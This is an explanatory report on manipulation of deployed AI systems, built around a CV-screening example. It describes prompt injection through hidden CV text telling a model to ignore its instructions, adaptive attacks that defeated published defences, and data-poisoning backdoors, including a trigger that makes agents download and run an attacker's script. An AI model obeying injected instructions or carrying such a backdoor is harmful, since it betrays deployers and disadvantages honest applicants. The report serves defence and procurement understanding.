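# Manipulation of Deployed AI Systems: Security Duties, Procurement and Liability

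## What is manipulation of an AI system, and who controls which part of it?

Manipulation of an AI system means deliberately causing it to misbehave through its inputs, its training data or its components. Someone might add a sentence to a document the system will read, slip false examples into the data it will learn from, or publish a doctored model for others to build on. Often the attacker doesn't need a password or a break-in. Researchers call the study of these attacks and the defences against them adversarial machine learning. In machine learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, a computer picks up patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older programs did.

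For example, an employer that receives more applications than its staff can read may buy a screening service that scores each CV against the job requirements. The firm selling the service rents a language model (a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own) from another company and adds its own software and instructions. One applicant adds a line to their CV in white text on a white background, telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary CV, but the software that extracts the text for the model also picks up the hidden line. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), used much the same example in December 2025 to explain the problem to security professionals.

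The attacks are older than the policy interest in them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that recognised computer worms. Lohn (2020) wrote a primer for policymakers, *Hacking AI*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn altered a photograph of a university building so slightly that a viewer would hardly notice. An image-recognition system had classified the original as a castle with 85.8 per cent confidence, but it classified the altered version as a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence. The attack took no more than twenty lines of code. Lohn concluded that anyone who uses machine learning accepts new weaknesses, that new defences may help only for a while, and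 that protection is most likely to come from the design of the whole system around the model. Lohn wrote mainly for the national security community, and also concluded that the United States would often lose more than it gained by mounting such attacks itself. Later documents address organisations of every kind. In November 2023 the NCSC issued guidelines, which 19 international partners endorsed. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) followed in January 2025. That December the European standards body ETSI adopted a standard with nearly the same provisions, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

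### Error, misuse and misbehaving agents

AI systems often fail without being manipulated. Lohn mentions a Twitter filter for misleading claims about COVID-19 that flagged a tweet urging people not to "give oxygen" to the idea that strong AI was near. Presumably the word "oxygen" triggered it. Nobody was trying to fool the filter, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy of this kind from their taxonomy.

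The difference matters to buyers because an accuracy figure describes performance on ordinary inputs. If a screening service misjudges one honest CV in fifty, the buyer cannot tell from that rate how it will treat a CV written to deceive the model. An applicant who finds wording that works can use it in every application and share it with friends. The buyer needs to know the service's adversarial robustness, which is how well it keeps working correctly when someone is trying to make it fail.

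Criminals who use AI as a tool are a separate problem. They have general-purpose AI write harmful code and look for weaknesses in other people's software, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In these cases the AI does what its user wants, and the victim is somebody else. The two problems overlap when a developer has trained a model to refuse such requests. A criminal who gets round the refusal with a cleverly worded request (a jailbreak) manipulates the model and then uses it as a tool. Vassilev and colleagues count the jailbreak as an attack on the AI system.

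Agents are AI systems that take actions, such as sending emails or running programs, in pursuit of a goal that someone has set. An agent can do things its owner never wanted even when no one has attacked it. The same assessment classes this as malfunction, which covers both unreliability and possible loss of control, according to the summary in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Malfunction can be hard to tell apart from manipulation. An agent that deletes files because it misread its task looks, from the outside, much like one that deletes them because a web page instructed it to. To tell which had happened, an investigator would need a record of what the agent had read.

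### How NIST sorts the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

The taxonomy divides AI systems into predictive and generative. A predictive system sorts or scores its inputs, for example by flagging spam or estimating how likely a borrower is to repay. A generative system produces text, images or other content. The CV screener is a generative model used for a predictive task, so attacks from both halves of the taxonomy can apply to it.

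An attacker can act while a model is learning or after it has gone into use. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that it later misbehaves. One variety plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in a CV. The attacker must be able both to plant the behaviour and to show the model the trigger later. Once a model is in use, the attacker works through its inputs. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and Lohn's photograph is one. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text sits in a document, email or web page that the model reads, as the white line in the CV does.

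Attacks differ in their goals. An attack on integrity makes the system behave wrongly in a way that suits the attacker, for instance by giving a weak candidate a top score. An attack on availability stops the system from serving other people, which a hidden line could do by giving the model a long, pointless task before it answers. An attack on privacy extracts confidential information, such as another applicant's details or facts about the model itself. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, the goal of a jailbreak. From here on, this report focuses on integrity and covers privacy attacks only where a survey or law counts them together with the others.

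An attacker may have access to the training data, the model, the questions sent to it, or the outside documents it takes in. The attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, meaning everything about the system, through gray-box to black-box, meaning little or nothing. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but defenders assume it in tests to learn how bad the worst case could be. They often do this by red-teaming, which is testing a system by attacking it with permission.

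A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, what they want, and what they can see and change. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote one in which the attacker is a job applicant, in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. The applicant controls everything in the PDF, including its fonts, colours and layers. The applicant also knows in a general way that employers screen by machine, but cannot see the system's instructions or query it. These limits may matter less in practice than they appear to, because Lohn points out that attackers can often use a model similar to the target instead, and anyone can open an account with a commercial language model and experiment on it.

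### Learned behaviour

If a payroll program pays people twice, a programmer can find the faulty line of code and correct it. A model also runs on code, but its behaviour comes mostly from its parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model's output fits the patterns in the data. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Training cannot separate the patterns a developer wants from those the developer would rather avoid, and Lohn describes a system that learns everything it can. A screening service can therefore misjudge a doctored CV even when every line of its software works as intended. The weakness is in the parameters and may exist without anyone having made a mistake.

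Conventional software can keep commands apart from the material they operate on, but a language model receives the screening firm's instructions and the applicant's CV as one run of text. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. David C argues that nothing in this process marks the first part as an order and the second as material to judge. He describes prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after safeguards are in place, and tells organisations to plan for it.

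### The supply chain

Vassilev and colleagues observe that, with generative AI, one organisation often collects data or trains the model while others build and run the applications. The CV case involves five kinds of party, which can typically see and change the following.

| Party | In the CV case | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Websites, public datasets, past hiring records | Its own content | Its own content, until someone collects it |
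| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | Training data, parameters, test results | The model |
| Provider | The firm selling the screening service | Its instructions and software, the text going into the model and the answer coming out | Instructions, software, connected tools, choice of model |
| Deployer | The employer | CVs as they look on the page, scores, settings | Job criteria, permissions, human review, choice of supplier |
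| Affected person | The applicant | The CV and the final decision | Everything in the CV file |

A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Both terms come from the EU AI Act of 2024. Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk categories, which carry its strictest duties. The UK government and ETSI use the terms "developer" and "system operator", which do not match the EU terms exactly. A developer is anyone who creates or adapts a model or system, which includes the company that trained the language model and very probably the screening firm. The screening firm may also be a system operator, because that term includes businesses that install AI for others under contract. A reseller that neither develops nor deploys anything is probably outside the UK code.

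The employer makes the hiring decision but sees the least of how the score was produced. The screening firm sees more, but *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) notes that some of the best-supported defences against prompt injection involve retraining the model, which a firm that rents a hosted model cannot do. Even the model developer may miss poisoned public data, which ETSI warns is likely to come to light only after training, if at all. ETSI wants developers to record the web address and date of what they collect so that they can at least check later. It also wants a developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve to tell the system operator, who then has to tell the people using the system, in this case the recruiters.

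The last row of the table differs from most accounts of AI risk, in which the system acts on the affected person. Here, as Barach stresses, the person being assessed supplies the evidence and has every reason to want a good result. Those who lose out may be other applicants, who wrote honest CVs and never learn why they dropped down the list.

### Where an outsider can interfere

The CV is the easiest point to reach. Zhang and colleagues found hidden text of this kind in roughly 1 per cent of the real CVs they examined. They distinguish applicants who hide an instruction to the model from those who hide keywords, such as skills they may not have, in the hope that the software will match them to the job. They call both prompt injection, although hidden keywords give no instruction and would not count under the narrower definition above. Hidden keywords are still manipulation, because the applicant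 has arranged for the machine to read something the recruiter cannot see. Openly false claims are different. Barach treats them as a problem of truthfulness, and they can fool a human reader just as well.

An attacker can also manipulate a system through its training data, though this is slower. Developers gather text from too many websites to vet each one. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker might buy a lapsed web domain that a public dataset still lists and put new content there. The screening firm may also train the model further on its own records. If the model keeps learning from incoming CVs, every applicant contributes to its training data.

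The model file matters most when the screening firm downloads a model instead of renting one. Somebody can publish a useful, free model that contains a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such backdoors survived further training by the firm that adopted the model, so adapting a model to recruitment might not remove the backdoor.

The damage an attacker can do depends on which tools the system is connected to. A CV screener that can only return a score can, at worst, return a wrong one. If the employer also lets it send invitations, update the personnel database or open other applicants' files, a hidden line in one CV might trigger any of those actions. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker with direct access to the tools could do.

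## How can inputs mislead a working system, and why is there no simple patch?

A model's weakness lies in its parameters, so there is no faulty line of code to patch. A developer who corrects the model's response to one misleading input may leave countless others that work just as well. Evasion is a useful example because a short calculation can show the whole attack.

### Evasion

In evasion, the attacker looks for the small change to an input that most increases the model's error. Researchers write this as a search for the change δ that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible, while no part of δ exceeds a limit ε. Here x is the input, f(x) is the model's answer, y is the right answer, and L (the loss) measures how wrong the answer is. The limit ε represents how much the attacker can change without anyone noticing. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss,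 while the attacker adjusts only the input to increase it.

A very simple model might classify a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels using 10,000 features, the brightness of each pixel from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and outputs "yes" if the score is above zero. In this example, every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. An attacker brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, so the 10,000 changes raise it by 1.0. A photograph that scored −0.5 now scores 0.5 and the output flips to "yes", although no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of its range.

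Random errors of the same size would do far less. If a poor camera shifted every pixel up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.0001 × √10,000, or 0.01. The attacker moves it a hundred times as far by choosing the direction of each shift. A system can therefore cope well with dust and bad lighting and still fail against someone trying to fool it. More pixels can make the system easier to fool. With a million pixels and weights of the same size, the attacker would need to shift each pixel by only 0.0001.

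When an input changes very slightly, large models often behave like a simple model that adds up weighted features, although they do much more than that overall. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate, for every feature, which direction of change increases the error and how fast. The attacker changes the input slightly in those directions, recalculates and repeats. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve towards oncoming traffic and caused stop signs to be misidentified as speed limit signs.

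### Attacks without access to the model

Most attackers cannot see the parameters of the system they want to fool, so how much they can learn depends on what the system returns. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see a model's numerical scores from those who see only its final answer. An attacker who sees scores can try small changes and keep the ones that raise the score. A yes-or-no answer reveals less per attempt, so the attacker needs more attempts. A screening service that shows applicants a match of 71 out of 100 is therefore easier to probe than one that reports only the decision.

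An attacker can also design an input using a similar model, without probing the target, so keeping a model secret makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. Models that learned the same task from similar data tend to pick up similar patterns, so an input that fools one often fools another, which researchers call transfer. Suppose a second model has the same 10,000 features as the first and weights of the same size, but its weights have the same sign on only three quarters of the features. The altered photograph still raises the second model's score by 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. That is half the effect it had on the first model, but it might still be enough to change the answer.

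### Prompt injection

Text has no equivalent of pixel brightness that an attacker could adjust slightly, so attackers who target language models mostly write instructions instead. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "prompt injection" to September 2022, when Simon Willison coined it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In the early cases, now called direct prompt injection, the attacker was the user, who typed something that overrode the developer's instructions. Indirect prompt injection, such as the white line in the CV, emerged in 2023 and made the user the victim. One planted page can affect every user whose system retrieves it, so the attacker can reach many more victims with no extra work. Researchers have also hidden instructions in images and sound recordings, for models that accept them.

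Nasr and colleagues distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection, two attacks that people often confuse, by whom the attacker works against. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's developer, usually to get harmful content, while in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but an injected instruction may ask for something harmless. Brodt and colleagues point out that an attacker does not need a jailbreak to get a model to do something it would do anyway. For example, a CV screener routinely gives high scores, so refusal training would not catch an injected instruction to give one more.

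Engineers at first expected a clean solution to prompt injection because SQL injection had one. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A careless website might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type SQL that changed what the command did. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before adding the visitor's entry, so the database treats the entry as a value whatever it contains. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places both attacks in a long family in which one channel carries commands and data together. The family includes attacks on old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the caller's voice, so callers could imitate the tones. Where engineers have largely solved the problem,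 they did so by separating commands from data, not by getting better at recognising malicious input.

Separating commands from data worked for SQL because its strict grammar lets a program tell exactly where a command ends and a value begins. English has no such boundary. Developers put markers around the different parts of a model's input, but the model processes the markers together with everything else and has only learned a tendency to respect them. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements showing that neither careful instructions nor further training reliably gets current models to keep instructions and data apart. A screening firm also can't strip out every sentence that reads like a command, because an honest CV may tell the reader to contact a former manager for a reference.

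SQL injection also gives the same result each time, whereas a language model's output can vary. An attack that fails once may work when repeated, so testers have to report success rates instead of a pass or fail.

### What the main defences guarantee and what they cost

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers to the altered inputs. Nasr and colleagues note that training on a fixed collection of old attacks has failed repeatedly, first for image models and then for language models. Training gives meaningful protection when the developer searches for new attacks on the current version of the model at every stage. Even then, the protection covers only the kinds of attack included in the search, and there is no proof that it holds. The search also adds a lot of computation. If it takes ten steps for each training example, and each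 step needs about as much computation as an ordinary update, training needs roughly eleven times as much in total.

A detection filter is a separate program, usually another model, that checks what goes into the main model or what comes out. Filters are popular because the buyer can add one without retraining anything. But a filter can't guarantee protection, because it is a learned model with the same kind of weakness, and an attacker can look for an input that fools both. It also flags honest applicants. Suppose that 1 per cent of CVs contain hidden text, roughly the share that Zhang and colleagues found, and that a filter catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 CVs, it would flag 90 with hidden text and 198 without it, so more than two thirds of the flagged applicants would have done nothing wrong.

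Certified robustness is the only one of the three that comes with a mathematical guarantee. One common method is randomised smoothing, in which the system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each and gives the model's most frequent answer. If the model gives that answer for a share p of the copies, no change shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is a standard statistical function, and length is straight-line distance across all the features. When p is 99 per cent, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so noise of strength 0.25 gives a guarantee against changes up to a length of about 0.58. The attack on the photograph has a length of 0.01 × √10,000, or 1.0, so a correct certificate would not cover it.

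Stronger noise would extend the guarantee, but it also hides more of the photograph, so the model makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The system may also have to judge thousands of noisy copies for each decision. For text, researchers can certify a model against narrow changes, such as swapping a few words for synonyms, but someone who writes a prompt injection can add a whole paragraph on any subject. Certification requires a defined set of possible changes, and nobody has a useful way to define all the paragraphs an attacker might write.

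Vassilev and colleagues list among the field's main challenges theoretical limits on robustness and trade-offs between the qualities that make an AI system trustworthy. Accuracy and robustness, for example, can conflict. Suppose a model uses 10,000 features, each of which averages 0.02 above zero for one class and 0.02 below zero for the other, but varies by about 1 from case to case. A single feature is nearly worthless, but for the first class their sum averages 200, with a random variation of about 100, so the model is right about 98 per cent of the time. An attacker who moves every feature by 0.04 in the wrong direction turns the 200 into −200, and the model is then wrong about 98 per cent of the time. The developer could protect the model by making it ignore these weak features, but it would lose the accuracy they provide.

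Cryptographers can often define security as resistance to every possible attacker with a given amount of computing power. Nobody has proved that a language model resists prompt injection in this sense. Testers can only attack a defence as hard as they can and see whether it holds. According to Nasr and colleagues, such testing can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Twelve defences, tested again

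Until recently, most developers of language model defences did not test them very hard. They often ran a published list of attacks against a new defence and reported how few succeeded. These attacks were static, meaning that they predated the defence. A real attacker can study the defence and change tactics, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

Nasr and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, used four kinds of adaptive attack to test 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The first method used the model's parameters to calculate promising changes, much as in the photograph example. The second trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they worked. The third kept a pool of attacks and repeatedly varied the best of them. For the fourth, the group held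 an online contest with more than 500 participants. In all four, the attacker tries something, sees how well it works, and uses the result to choose the next attempt.

| Type of defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds wording that marks the trusted text, repeats the user's task or discourages harmful answers | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%. RPO: 96% to 98% |
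| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%. StruQ: every case tested. MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to screen inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%. PIGuard: 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel: every case tested. MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

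Adaptive attacks sometimes succeeded far more often than static ones. Static attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2 per cent of the time, and the adaptive search raised that to 96 per cent. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, static attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. Many of the attacks that got past the filters looked like an office policy or a routine step the system had to complete before doing what the user wanted. A filter strict enough to stop them would also have stopped much ordinary business text.

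MELON, one of the twelve designs, runs the AI system twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the system takes the same action both times, the material probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. The search found text that triggered the action only during the real run, even though the attacker knew nothing about the second one. Once the attacker had read how MELON works, the search quickly found a more reliable way to do this.

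On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them with limited information and feedback.

These results do not measure how likely a particular company is to suffer an attack. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, and they did not measure how much effort it took. In the tests of filters, the search used the filter's confidence scores, which a job applicant could not see. The tests also differed from one defence to the next, so PIGuard's 71 per cent does not make it the best of the twelve. For a buyer, the study shows that a low success rate against static attacks is very weak evidence that a defence works. The group still considers filters useful as one part of a larger defence, since they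 stop some careless or opportunistic attackers.

### How the leading models score now

The developers of leading models have since changed how they train and test them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, introduced an automated attacker that improves by practising against other models. OpenAI said its latest models already scored so well on common robustness tests that the tests could show little further improvement. Training against GPT-Red is closer to the kind of adversarial training that has worked for images, because the attacks change as the model improves.

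When developers release a model, they describe its tests and report the results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect prompt injection attacks in OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, averaged over single queries, up from 96.23 per cent. It resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. OpenAI had also trained Astra against GPT-Red, so these figures probably show its best performance.

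The other test came from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. It used 1,810 selected attacks on models that were writing code, using software tools or operating a computer. The attacks were meant to make the model steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money without permission. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5 per cent for Astra, down from 27.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Gray Swan had collected the attacks by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so presumably nobody had adapted them to Astra. The test was therefore closer to what Nasr and colleagues call a static test than to an adaptive one.

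Smaller models from the same company can be much more vulnerable to attack. In October 2026 OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users GPT-6 Sol and free users GPT-6 Luna. Sol resisted 97.13 per cent of indirect attacks and Luna 95.80 per cent, according to 鲍's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If the tests were comparable, attacks succeeded about 20 times as often on Luna as on Astra. A screening firm that switches to a cheaper model could make its service much easier to manipulate, and the employer might never notice. Even a good score applies only to the version tested, and OpenAI published a card for the successor, GPT-6.2, on 17 November.

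In Anthropic's tests, how often attacks succeeded depended heavily on what the model was doing. According to VentureBeat's report on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure had reached 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. In June, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the newer model's system card, gives it a success rate of 0.41 per cent for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

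A buyer should ask whether a percentage like that is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If 0.41 per cent of all attempts succeeded, and each attempt was independent, an attacker who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 56 per cent of the time. If 0.41 per cent of scenarios had at least one successful attack in 200 attempts, the model is far more secure.

Both companies have made progress, but neither has eliminated prompt injection. OpenAI called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" in a statement that Narisetty and colleagues quote. Training a model to be suspicious can also cause false alarms. The Wallstreetcn article mentions that OpenAI's models sometimes mistook ordinary obstacles in a test for prompt injections.

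### Low failure rates and repeated attempts

Suppose a supplier tells an employer that attacks on its screening service succeed 1 per cent of the time. The risk from one attempt is low, but it grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent and n at 500, the chance that the service withstands every attempt is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 99 per cent. At the 0.21 per cent failure rate from OpenAI's own tests of Astra, 500 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time.

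Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can exaggerate how often repeated attempts succeed. Narisetty and colleagues quote figures for an adaptive system that Gray Swan used to attack an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, during coding tasks. The attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38 per cent of the time with ten and 99 per cent with a hundred. The likely reason for the gap is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeeded half the time on one task in ten and never on the other nine, the average success rate would be 5 per cent, but no number of attempts would break more than a tenth of the tasks. An attacker who can pick the task would pick a vulnerable one.

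The attempts can also come from many people. If an employer receives 10,000 applications a year and 1 per cent contain hidden text, it faces 100 attempts even if no applicant tries twice. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one will succeed in about 63 per cent of years. That failure rate is tolerable for the employer, since a success might mean one undeserved interview, but it may be far too high for a company whose AI system can make payments, where one success could be very expensive.

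One safeguard outside the model is for the deployer to limit how often each person may submit something. This helps against an attacker who has to practise on the live system, but it does nothing about a job applicant who spends an evening testing wording on a similar model through their own account. That applicant may fail 499 times before finding a line that works, and the employer receives only one CV.

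## How can training data be corrupted, and could a buyer tell?

Someone who poisons a model's training data can choose wording in advance and teach the model to respond to it, whereas an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV has to find wording that happens to work. The poisoned model can keep responding to the chosen wording for as long as the model is in use.

### What poisoning can do

The crudest kind of poisoning makes a model worse at everything, as an attacker might do by filling part of the training data with nonsense. In the experiments reported in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), models got worse at predicting ordinary text as the corrupted share grew, roughly following a power law (each doubling of the share multiplied the damage by about the same factor). A developer has a good chance of noticing serious damage of this kind because the model does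 worse on ordinary tests.

A targeted attack causes one chosen error in a model and leaves its other behaviour unchanged. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, trained an image model on a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures after replacing 1,000 of them, or 0.00025 per cent. In 60 per cent of cases, the model then gave a particular picture the wrong label the researchers had chosen. A poisoned CV screener might mark down graduates of one small college and treat everyone else fairly. Its overall accuracy would hardly change, because few applicants went there.

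A backdoor gives the attacker more control, because the attacker also chooses what sets it off.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose a screening firm trains a simple model on 10,000 past CVs, each labelled "interview" or "reject". Like the photograph classifier described earlier, the model adds up weighted features. One feature is whether the CV contains the phrase "cobalt meadow seventeen". An attacker slips in 50 weak CVs that contain the phrase and are labelled "interview".

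At first the model gets these 50 wrong, so training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Giving more credit for poor qualifications would cause mistakes on thousands of honest CVs. Raising the weight on the phrase corrects the 50 without affecting the honest CVs, because none of them contains it. Training therefore keeps raising that weight until the phrase outweighs everything else on the page.

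If the employer tests the model on 1,000 honest CVs, none of them contains the phrase, so its weight adds nothing to any score and the model looks almost exactly like a clean one. Guessing the phrase is also hopeless, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion ordered three-word phrases, and trying a thousand a second would take more than 30 years. A language model has no single weight for a phrase, but training pushes its parameters in the same direction for the same reason.

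### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models for each combination of settings.

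Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To measure this, the group gave the models 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what they wrote. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and a rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled.

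The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents were 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The screening example suggests a likely reason: clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to make a model unlearn its response to it. Clean text may still have some effect, since in a smaller experiment, further training on it slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

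The behaviour was fairly harmless, because a recruiter who received gibberish instead of an assessment would notice at once. The models also hadn't gone through the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

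A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a much more dangerous backdoor. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. Any file path containing the word "anthropic" was meant to trigger the agents to download and run a script from the attacker's website. Given 32 tries at each request containing such a path, the largest agent issued the command at least once for 92.7 per cent of the requests. Without a trigger it almost never did so, and the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on general tests.

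An attacker who uses an ordinary trigger like this doesn't need access to the victim's computer later, because the victim's own folder names can set off the backdoor. The poisoned data was also hard to spot. Documents that stated the rule in prose, such as a note about a software change, worked far better than mock conversations that acted it out, which succeeded for only 3.2 per cent of requests.

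However, the attack took about 500,000 documents, or 0.1 per cent of the training text. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and a trigger made of rare punctuation, the agent issued the command for 1.4 per cent of requests, though they tested this in only one training run. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many documents a harmful backdoor would need. More worryingly, the success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 92.7 per cent in the largest, and leading commercial models are far larger than any in the experiment.

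### Getting documents into the training data

Writing 250 documents is easy. Anthropic argued that attackers' main difficulty was getting their text into a developer's dataset. Carlini and colleagues had studied this problem in 2023, when they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. Many image collections are lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately, so an attacker can swap pictures by buying lapsed domains, as described earlier. They calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either of two large collections for $60. For the smaller one, that is about 40,000 pictures, or 40 times as many as they replaced in their own test.

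Carlini and colleagues also found a weakness in Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of all its articles on a predictable schedule. Someone who edits an article just before it is copied can get the edit into the permanent snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles this way, although limits on editing would probably prevent an attack that large.

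The group warned the maintainers of all ten datasets it had studied, and six began to publish a cryptographic hash for each picture. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes it. The group also added a hash check to the most popular download tool, so a developer can now discard any picture that has changed since the maintainer listed it. The check can also discard many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

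A hash also cannot show that a file was clean originally. To check that, a developer needs to know the data's provenance, meaning where each item came from and what has happened to it since. The web addresses and dates that ETSI wants developers to record are a basic form of provenance information. If a source later turns out to be poisoned, the developer can work out which models were trained on it, but may have to retrain them.

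An attacker could corrupt text data by posting comments under other people's web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated this without posting anything. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of a large sample of pages. When they replaced those comments with their own text, 71.9 per cent of it survived the software that extracts text from a page, and 5.5 per cent of that survived the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying these three rates gives an overall success rate of about 0.13 per cent. To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated software.

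Graf and colleagues also found that such comments could make a model favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Later training on clean data removed much of this bias, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that backdoors survived better in larger models. One possible reason is that a bias towards a company affects ordinary answers, which later training can correct, while a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears.

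### Poisoning after purchase

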